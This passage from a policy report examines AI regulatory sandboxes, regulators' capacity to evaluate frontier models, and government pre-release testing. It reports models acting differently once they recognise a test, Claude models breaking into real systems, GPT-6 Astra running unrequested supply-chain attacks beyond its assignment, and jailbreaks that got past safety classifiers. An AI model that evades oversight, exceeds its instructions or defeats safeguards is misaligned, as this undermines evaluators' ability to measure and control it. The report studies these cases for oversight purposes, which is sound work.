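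Both comparisons produced nearly the same results. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entry than the comparison firms did, or about $700,000 on an average deal. The chance that a firm raised any capital in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, compared with an average of 6%. The extra funding peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters and the estimated percentage can depend on how the calculation treats those zeros. Cornelli and colleagues found a similar effect using two other statistical methods designed for data with many zeros.

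Investors might value sandbox firms more highly because a case officer's advice reduces the legal risk. Admission might also signal quality, if investors assume that the FCA has picked good firms. The study found evidence for both. Firms gained less if their chief executive already had a background in law or finance, which suggests that the legal advice was useful to the others. The effect on funding was also strongest in the first two quarters, when many firms would still have been testing. Bud, for example, waited four months after acceptance just to get its restricted licence. Investors must therefore have been responding at least partly to the admission itself rather than to test results.

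The FCA insists that it does not pick winners, but Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in another study of its sandbox, quote Deloitte's finding that acceptance made firms more credible to investors and customers. They also point out that better companies may be more likely to apply, in which case an investor could learn something from the application alone.

A stamp of approval may hurt firms that do not get one, and Allen worries that they will find it harder to innovate. This would also complicate the study's result, because some of the 15% could be money that investors moved from the comparison firms to the participants. Cornelli and colleagues assume that one firm's funding does not affect another's, because each deal is tiny compared with the £3.8 billion of venture capital invested in Britain in 2016. That assumption is reasonable for the market as a whole, but less so for two payment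 start-ups that approach the same investor.

The economists acknowledge that firms do not enter the sandbox at random. Matching firms on age and location cannot account for the quality of their ideas or teams. They also warn that more funding for participants does not show that a sandbox benefits society, since sandboxes often cost public money and it was too early to measure effects on consumers or financial stability.

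A later version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found that participants were significantly more likely than comparable firms to still be in operation, and that they patented substantially more. This is compatible with eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator’s sandbox have collapsed*, because start-ups often fail and a failure rate means little without the rate for similar firms outside the sandbox.

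Participants that belonged to large or listed companies did not raise more capital after entry. There were only eight of them, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the stamp-of-approval explanation, because investors do not need the FCA's approval to take HSBC seriously. They do not need it for frontier developers either. A gain of $700,000 would also be less than 0.1% of the $1 billion in annual research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan use to identify these developers.

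### Priority, fees and subsidies

The AI Act explicitly favours small firms. SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU have priority access to national sandboxes if they meet the entry conditions. They also enter free of charge, although an authority may recover exceptional costs. The Act does not extend free entry to large companies, so authorities may charge them. The Act also requires sandbox procedures to be simple enough for SMEs with few legal and administrative staff.

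Some schemes also pay participants. Singapore's privacy sandbox offered to cover up to half of eligible costs, such as staff, professional services and software, for a six-month project. EIT Health, a European health innovation programme, gave six start-ups a total of €180,000 in 2020 to help them access medical data.

A fee would hardly deter a frontier developer. Priority for start-ups could matter more, because sandboxes such as Norway's and Spain's have few places. If a start-up and a frontier developer both applied for the last place in an EU sandbox, officials would have a legal reason to choose the start-up, but this priority has no effect if the frontier developer never applies.

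### The decision to join

The table compares a start-up with one product in a regulated field to a frontier developer considering a trial of its own chatbot.

| Consideration | Start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Legal help it may be unable to afford | One authority's view, on top of its own lawyers' advice |
| Credibility with investors | Often a large gain | Little or no gain |
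| Enforcement relief | Protection from a fine that could close the firm | Protection in one part of a worldwide business |
| Speed | Possibly a quicker route to a lawful sale | Probably a later release |
| Disclosure | Details of one product | Safeguards, weaknesses and perhaps training methods |
| Staff time | A large share of a small team | A small share, but of specialists in short supply |
| Publicity | Usually welcome | Risk of damaging headlines |

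Guidance is most valuable to a firm whose whole business depends on one legal question. Finterai, a Norwegian start-up, wanted to help banks detect money laundering with machine learning, but privacy rules prevented the banks from sharing their customers' transactions. In the Norwegian sandbox, it explored federated learning, which lets several banks train a model together without sharing their data. The trial helped clarify who would be responsible for the data and how much of it the system could use, and without those answers Finterai might have had no product to sell.

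A frontier developer sells many products in many countries, so an answer from one authority resolves little of its legal uncertainty. The Datasphere Initiative finds that large multinational companies are less interested in clarifying one country's rules than in anticipating differences between markets, influencing how standards work in practice and strengthening their reputation. Meta's trial in Singapore suggests that such companies will still enter a sandbox when they have a narrow question about a particular product.

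Protection from fines could in principle be worth more to a frontier developer than to a start-up, because fines under the AI Act can rise with worldwide turnover. The Act protects sandbox participants from administrative fines if they act in good faith and follow the sandbox's requirements. But this protection does not cover claims from people harmed by the product, and a frontier developer can survive a fine that would bankrupt a start-up.

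The two companies also differ in what they could do without a sandbox. A payment start-up may be unable to sell its product until a regulator authorises it, so a trial of nine or ten months can still be the quickest way to market. A frontier developer can usually release a chatbot without asking for permission, and the underlying model may be out of date before such a trial ends. In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only two months after giving selected partners Claude Mythos Preview.

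An exit report is also less useful to the developer, because it could speed up only an assessment that an ordinary chatbot doesn't need. Under the Commission's November rules, participation does not create a formal presumption of compliance, although the Datasphere Initiative suggests that it may.

Having to disclose information may be what most deters frontier developers. Unlike a start-up that rents its model, a frontier developer has training secrets to reveal, and a leak of its safeguards could help attackers as well as competitors. One expert whom the Datasphere Initiative consulted said that AI sandboxes often examine models more deeply than traditional sandboxes examine products, which raises questions about intellectual property. If the AI Office opened its own sandbox, it would also be responsible for enforcing the Act against the developer. The developer might reasonably fear that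 revealing a problem with one chatbot would lead to an investigation of everything else built on the same model.

Bad results also carry different risks for start-ups and frontier developers. TORTUS could publish its high rate of out-of-scope clinical notes because the same trial showed that its safeguards worked. A similar result for ChatGPT would be news around the world, and people suing OpenAI might use it in court. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the participant and the authority agree. This gives the developer some protection, but it could also keep the most useful findings from other regulators and the public.

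Finally, a developer that wants an official body to examine its model has an alternative to a sandbox. Several frontier developers already have voluntary agreements with government testers.

### When large firms would gain more

Sandboxes are not always easier for small firms. The Datasphere Initiative warns that many schemes assume an applicant already has a clear use, a mature product and staff who can deal with regulators. This can exclude young start-ups and companies using AI for the first time. Participants need a dedicated team and must attend regular meetings, which is easier for a bank than for a firm of five people. About two-thirds of applicants to the FCA's first seven cohorts were unsuccessful, so their effort in applying was wasted.

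Priority and free entry therefore partly offset start-ups' disadvantage. The mix of participants could change if regulators started to recruit large firms. According to its *Innovation Insights 2025*, the FCA planned to engage more broadly with established companies in 2026, particularly in wholesale markets and general insurance.

The balance would change more if a sandbox offered broad waivers, as the proposed SANDBOX Act in the United States would. A waiver is worth more to a larger business, but applying for one costs much the same. If a rule costs a company $1 a year for each user, a waiver would save a start-up with 10,000 users $10,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of applying. It would save a developer with 100 million users $100 million a year. That would easily pay for a team of lawyers to apply, and would give the developer a reason to join even without investors' approval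 or free guidance.

Few frontier developers enter sandboxes, partly because of what today's sandboxes offer. They offer guidance, which attracts firms that lack it. Waivers would attract the firms with the most expensive obligations. Capping the number of users in a trial would limit how much a developer saves from a waiver, but it would also remove much of the developer's reason to apply.

### A flaw or the intended result?

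If a sandbox is meant to help small firms enter regulated markets, the absence of frontier developers is the intended result. The best evidence available shows a gain in funding for small firms but not for large ones. Places are scarce, so giving one to a frontier developer would probably take it from a company that would benefit more.

More participation by large developers would also bring regulators into close contact with the world's most powerful AI companies. This would increase the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Allen considers sandboxes highly conducive to capture, and the Datasphere Initiative lists the chance to help design regulation among the benefits for large companies. Some risk already exists, because a developer that supplies tools to a sandbox can build a relationship with the regulator without submitting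 its own model to a trial.

Low participation by frontier developers is a serious flaw if governments expect to learn about frontier models from sandboxes. Allen argues that regulators can learn only a limited amount from participants who do not represent the wider market. AI sandboxes lack the companies that know how the models were trained and can change them. Regulators instead see note-taking tools and banking assistants, whose makers often know little about the underlying model.

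Free entry or a few reserved places would not bring in frontier developers, because neither fees nor competition for places is the main reason they stay away. A regulator would have to make disclosure and delay less burdensome, or offer a result that counted toward the developer's legal duties for its models. Even then, the first volunteers would probably be the developers most confident of a good result, so a successful trial would be weak evidence about the models of those that stayed out.

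## Do regulators have the capacity to evaluate these models?

If a frontier developer volunteered a model for a trial, most regulators could not judge the results alone. The EU's specialist unit for the most advanced models has about 40 people, and national sandboxes exist mainly to help companies comply with the law. Even experienced evaluators are running out of tests hard enough for the newest models.

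### What an evaluation takes

To evaluate a frontier model, a regulator needs at least the following:

- Specialists in several unrelated subjects. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).
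- Computing power. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the 200,000 chip-hours that OpenAI spent on one part of its search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra would cost $600,000.
- Deep access to the model. Testers learn more if they can switch off its safeguards and read its written reasoning.
- Security clearance. Officials who check a model's advice on nuclear material have to know the right answer, which may be secret.
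- Tests that still discriminate between models. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the test cannot show which one is more dangerous.

Regulators need much less evaluation capacity to run a sandbox for ordinary products. In the AI Airlock, Britain's sandbox for medical AI, participants ran their own tests. That was workable for a tool that writes clinical notes, because a doctor can compare a note with what the patient said. The same arrangement would be weak for a frontier model, because almost no one but the developer could tell whether the tests were good enough.

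### The specialist evaluators

The AI Office has unusually strong legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, order safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

The unit that would use these powers is small. tportal puts its staff at 37, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 36. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, the Associated Press reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The unit would have roughly doubled if they had all been extra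 safety staff, but the New York Times still put it at about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

If 40 people, including managers and lawyers, were divided equally among the Commission's five examples of systemic risk, each risk would have a team of eight. The Commission told the Parliament that most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit may therefore have less expertise in subjects such as biology. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned the Commission against using all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control.

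Estimates of the staff required are much higher. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives a figure of more than 150, citing the AI researcher Théophile Touzet. The German MEP Axel Voss wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. These are rough judgments, because nobody had enforced binding rules of this kind before.

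The EU's AI Office has recruited slowly, largely because EU salaries are lower than those at AI companies. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. At least two people left the AI Office for Britain's AISI in 2025, so the two bodies were also competing with each other for staff.

AISI started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's initial €46.5 million. Voss put AISI's staff at more than 150, but that figure is old, from an article written months before the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that AISI's American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI.

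The US body, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is tiny by the industry's standards. A developer that spent $1 billion a year on AI research would spend $10 million in less than four days. At the chip price assumed above, OpenAI's jailbreak search alone would cost 6% of the centre's budget.

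The centre also has problems that more money would not solve. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the arrangement could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others expect it to bring more influence and perhaps more funding. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it still does good work.

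### National sandboxes in the EU

National authorities are further behind. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, used public documents to assess each member state's progress towards a sandbox by June 2025. Only Spain had one running. Five states (Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) were actively preparing one, and four (Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) had declared definite intentions. Sixteen had published no detailed plans, though some may have been working on one without announcing it. Greece is in none of these groups, so they add up to 26 states.

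Most of the ten states with an AI sandbox or definite plans for one had already run a sandbox for financial firms. Experience may make the next scheme easier to design, as Ahern suggests, but governments keen on sandboxes may simply be quicker to set up both kinds.

It is unclear how many sandboxes are running in late 2026. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service still used Ahern's count, which included only Spain's. Spain's sandbox finished its first round in June. Finland had expected its rules to be in force by February, so it may have opened a sandbox since.

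The slow appointment of authorities suggests that many countries are not close to ready. Each state had until August 2025 to name the authority that would supervise the AI Act, and a sandbox needs such an authority to run it. In November 2026, 16 states had still not fully completed this step, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Ευρώπη* (2026). Ten had made a provisional choice that needed formal approval. The other six were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Ahern had counted Croatia and Hungary among the more advanced states, which suggests that announced plans are a poor guide to which sandboxes will open on time.

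The clearest sign of a sandbox's capacity is the number of trials it can supervise. Spain's sandbox accepted 12 of 44 applications, and Norway's privacy sandbox takes four projects a year. Ahern says the numbers are so low because supervision is hands-on and an AI sandbox needs people who understand the technology, product safety, the AI Act and fundamental rights. It also has to work with the authorities for data protection, consumer protection, equality and competition, because their powers continue to apply during a trial.

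Ahern warns that companies may lose trust in a sandbox if its staff do not understand the systems they review. This matters for a recruitment tool, and it would matter much more for a frontier model if officials could not judge the developer's explanation of its safeguards.

### Why more staff would not be enough

METR, the independent evaluator that investigated OpenAI's agents in August, has far more experience with frontier models than any sandbox authority. One of its main measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes almost every task in a set,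 the results show only that its limit lies beyond those tasks.

Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to build them and measure how long people take to complete them. If an evaluator wanted 50 tasks of 40 hours each and asked three professionals to attempt every one, the attempts alone would take 6,000 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. A better model could make the tasks obsolete soon afterwards.

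Other leading benchmarks have become too easy for the best models in about a year. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the set saturated. Tests of dangerous skills can reach the same point. With its restrictions loosened, Astra reached 92% on OpenAI's exploit requests, which leaves little room to measure a stronger successor.

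Results also depend on the software around the model. On the day Astra launched, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A regulator who used only the standard set-up would have badly underestimated the model's best performance.

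A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If a model misuses its access in 2% of real tasks, but recognises half of all tests and never misuses its access in those, the regulator would measure a misuse rate of 1%, half the true rate. When OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Sol recognised tests, it could detect only recognition that appeared in the model's written reasoning.

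Models can also behave less carefully when they believe they are in a test. The Claude models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests might have been more careful if Anthropic had not told them they were in a simulation. A regulator therefore cannot assume that test results always err in the same direction.

Evaluation is still useful despite these problems. A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry out that attack, whether or not it detected the test. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a longer test, better tools or a more realistic setting might have produced a success. Sandbox authorities would often have to interpret such failures, since a developer enters a trial hoping to show that nothing goes wrong.

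### Whether supervising trials builds skill

Allen doubts that regulators learn enough from sandboxes to justify the expense, even though this learning is one of the main justifications for them. She points out that regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to comply from the start and therefore don't need one, or about firms that claim the law does not apply to them. The second gap is serious for AI, because a company that disputes the regulator's authority may be the one that most needs oversight.

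Allen worries about regulatory capture partly because a regulator that gets most of its information from the industry may gradually adopt the industry's view of the world, especially when the technology is complicated and the regulator has too little expertise to question it. A sandbox adds to this danger because the regulator chose the participant and may feel responsible for its success. The regulator may also be reluctant to share what it learns with counterparts that supervise rival firms. Allen compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators failed to discuss risks that cut across their separate fields.

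Allen cites a 2019 report by a UN special advocate's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. The report also found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial, often more cheaply through an office that gives firms informal advice.

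Supporters reply that regulators gain skill by working with real products, and Spain offers some evidence for this. It chose a varied group of high-risk systems, and the European Parliamentary Research Service credits the experience with enabling the Spanish authority to publish its guidelines in December 2025. The official technical standards for such systems were still unfinished, so the guidelines gave companies across the EU some practical advice earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

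The AI Airlock is a better answer to Allen's argument for informal advice, because it shows that some questions need a trial. TORTUS and the regulator could not have learned by talking that one of the company's safeguards helped only in simulation, since neither knew it beforehand.

But practice does not necessarily teach regulators to foresee new risks. Allen draws on law professor Douglas Sarro's study of how Canadian securities regulators supervised cryptocurrency trading platforms in sandboxes. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance, or after consumers had suffered harm serious enough to attract public attention. They also kept using their sandbox tools long after the platforms had nominally left, so the trials did not lead to a clear return to the ordinary rules.

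Regulators probably learn most about the kind of work they do in a trial. Officials who help a bank test a document tool can become good at spotting document errors and unclear responsibilities, but they will not learn how to test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The argument for using sandboxes as training is therefore strongest for product supervision. To learn to evaluate frontier models, officials would have to run such evaluations or work closely with people who do, and they would need enough technical knowledge beforehand to understand what they saw.

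### Ways to close the gap

Member states could pool their staff in joint sandboxes, which would help small countries that cannot employ a specialist in every subject. In mid-2025, Ahern found no sign that any were pursuing this, and few successful examples in finance. Pooling would make better use of existing staff, but if none of the 27 national authorities had a specialist in biological weapons, it would not provide one.

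Outside experts could fill some of these gaps by advising on what to test, though people would still be needed to run the tests. The AI Office has a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which the European Commission describes as its link to the scientific community. A separate Advisory Forum represents industry, academia and civil society. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office presented a review of recent progress in AI at the forum's meeting on 16 November, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

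A regulator could hire an evaluator such as METR to evaluate these models. METR's brief investigation at OpenAI suggests that a small team can learn a lot if it has access, and a regulator with legal powers could insist on better terms than METR had. The regulator would still need its own staff to choose the evaluator, define the questions and recognize weak answers. It should also ask whether the evaluator depends on the same developer for access or future work.

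The AI Office seems to be starting by examining tests that others have run. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and that some of them asked about independent external evaluations of models. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation under Article 92 of the Act, though this threat is credible only if it has the capacity to do so. Starting with existing tests is a sensible use of 40 people, because finding the gaps in a developer's evidence takes less time than repeating all of its tests.

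Money from industry could pay for more staff, but sandbox fees from a handful of large companies would be small and irregular. They would also give the authority a financial reason to attract and please participants, which would increase the risk of capture. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers would avoid this because companies would pay whether or not they joined the sandbox. If ten developers each spent $1 billion a year on research, a 0.5% levy on that spending would raise $50 million a year, five times the US centre's budget. A levy would not remove the limits on public salaries, and governments would have to keep developers from influencing how the regulator spent the money.

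The most practical remedy is for a central body to evaluate models while sandboxes test particular uses. Britain already works roughly this way. AISI tests frontier models, and the finance and medicines regulators run product trials. In the EU, the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models, and MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and manage a sandbox. National authorities could then concentrate on questions they have a reasonable chance of judging well, such as whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

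This division saves scarce expertise only if the two sides share what they find. Even within the AI Office, the innovation and policy coordination unit handles support for sandboxes, not the safety unit, according to EUbusiness. National sandboxes would need to know about a model's known weaknesses and any important changes between versions, and the AI Office would need early reports of faults that appear in real products. Otherwise a national authority could spend six months testing a product's safeguards without knowing that the AI Office had already seen the underlying model bypass similar ones.

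## How do sandboxes compare with government testing before release?

Specialist government bodies in Britain and the United States already test frontier models, often before the public gets access. Their tests examine a model instead of a product, involve no customers and give the developer no legal relief. The developer still decides whether to release the model. The EU has a compulsory alternative. In June 2026 the US government used export control law, not its testing programme, to force a model off the market.

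### What the testers see

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Sandbox participants such as NHS England had nothing comparable to the access for government testers described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added safeguard. It also gave them descriptions of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses, its detailed rules on prohibited requests, and live scores from its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day during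 critical phases.

Government testers used this access to find several ways past Anthropic's early classifiers. One was a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of prohibited behaviour. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because patching that one technique would not have stopped similar ones. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release, so the work was more like a long collaboration than a pass-or-fail inspection. Anthropic chose which findings to publish, but it had little reason to invent faults in its own product.

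The tests concentrate on dangers to national security, where governments have knowledge that companies lack. Much of the testing focuses on cybersecurity, but the US centre also works on chemistry. With the data company Scale AI, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models answered about half the questions correctly and the best answered about 67%, so the test can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

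AISI publishes only some of its test results, but CAISI no longer publishes its safety reports, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. A developer can still act on a private report, but a hospital or bank choosing a model, or a regulator running a sandbox, can do so only if the testers share it with them.

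### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra

One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. A later version did so in six of ten.

A test with a long chain of steps is demanding because one failure can end the attempt. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that finished 30% of attempts would succeed at about 96.3% of individual steps, and one that finished 60% would succeed at about 98.4%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of completed attacks.

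Ten attempts are too few to establish that the later version was better. If both versions were equally capable, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this large. The results are much stronger evidence that both versions could complete the attack, which matters most if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate is 30%, and a 99% chance if it is 60%. Real attackers might not get five attempts, because a failed one could alert the target. A real network may also be better defended than a simulated one.

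Neither score is known to have changed a decision. AISI's scores support Anthropic's caution in limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners, but Anthropic did not give them as the reason.

In September, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). As with OpenAI's own adversarial tests, these percentages are not rates for ordinary use, but a model more than four times as likely as its predecessor to exceed its instructions in the same tests deserves closer supervision.

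AISI published this result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but no public evidence links them to its decisions to release Astra or to restrict advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI based that restriction on its own assessments, and reportedly did the same when it later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

Government testing had its clearest effect when it found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers. A developer can repair a safeguard within days or weeks and lose little. If testers find that a model is too capable, or too willing to act on its own, the developer may have to delay a product, but the testers cannot force it to.

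### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the preceding weeks, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

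The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor failure. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

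Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it added to the tools attackers already had, and by that standard the suspension protected almost nobody. The government could reply that a technique that defeats a safeguard on a minor request might also work on a serious one, and that nobody could know how far it went without investigating. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but it is less persuasive for a suspension of more than two weeks, especially since Anthropic reports that the government at first gave it only verbal evidence.

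The legal basis was unusual. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Commerce used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds for the order:

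- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia

Mayer Brown considers the government's use of both novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its source code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as controlled technology. Fable 5's users also never received the model, but sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. Commerce had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests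 that the bill's supporters thought Commerce lacked that power.

The rule on military intelligence services raises another difficulty, because it concerns particular countries, while the order applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the government some factual basis for seeing a risk. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers.

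On 26 June, Commerce allowed a group of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts the interruption at 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought both were extraordinarily strong.

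Commerce gave other reasons for lifting the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026). It had reassessed the risk that the models would reach foreign intelligence services, and Anthropic had promised to report security risks and malicious activity and to work with the government on future releases. Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

Testing before release therefore did not protect Anthropic from intervention by the government whose experts had taken part. Anthropic had no assurance comparable to the FCA's individual guidance, and no rule stated how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would intervene. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy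 it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale could make decisions more predictable, although companies that sell models have an interest in where the thresholds are set.

### US policy after the suspension

An executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary process for developers and the government to cooperate on frontier releases. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished a framework for the tests, which cover models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not publish the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

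The government has also influenced releases through requests to developers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Mondaq reports that a developer launching a new generation of models on 26 June agreed to such a limit as a short-term step. Compliance is legally voluntary, but a company that had just seen its competitor's models become unavailable for two weeks would have found it hard to refuse.

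Anthropic responded to its own suspension by promising government testers more access. It said it would give them early versions of both its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and supply computing power for their research. This help could partly ease the testers' shortage of resources, but it would also make them more dependent on a company they are meant to examine.

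Later measures were also voluntary. CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In the autumn, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor chosen by the company it audits can be useful but is a weaker check than a government test.

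California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage risks and gives public bodies ways to check those claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report predicts that many governments will want assurance that a model has been properly tested for safety before they allow its release, but it presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

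### Compulsory evaluation in the EU

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not its provider agrees. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it does so. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

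The Commission starts by issuing a decision that specifies the access it wants and sets a deadline. It can ask for access to the model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must remove technical obstacles that would seriously interfere with the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators did, so that the provider can't learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

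Independent experts may carry out the evaluation. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the AI Act's Scientific Panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such links do not automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification over contracts could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, who often learn to test frontier models by working with developers. The provider may object to an expert, but must give reasons.

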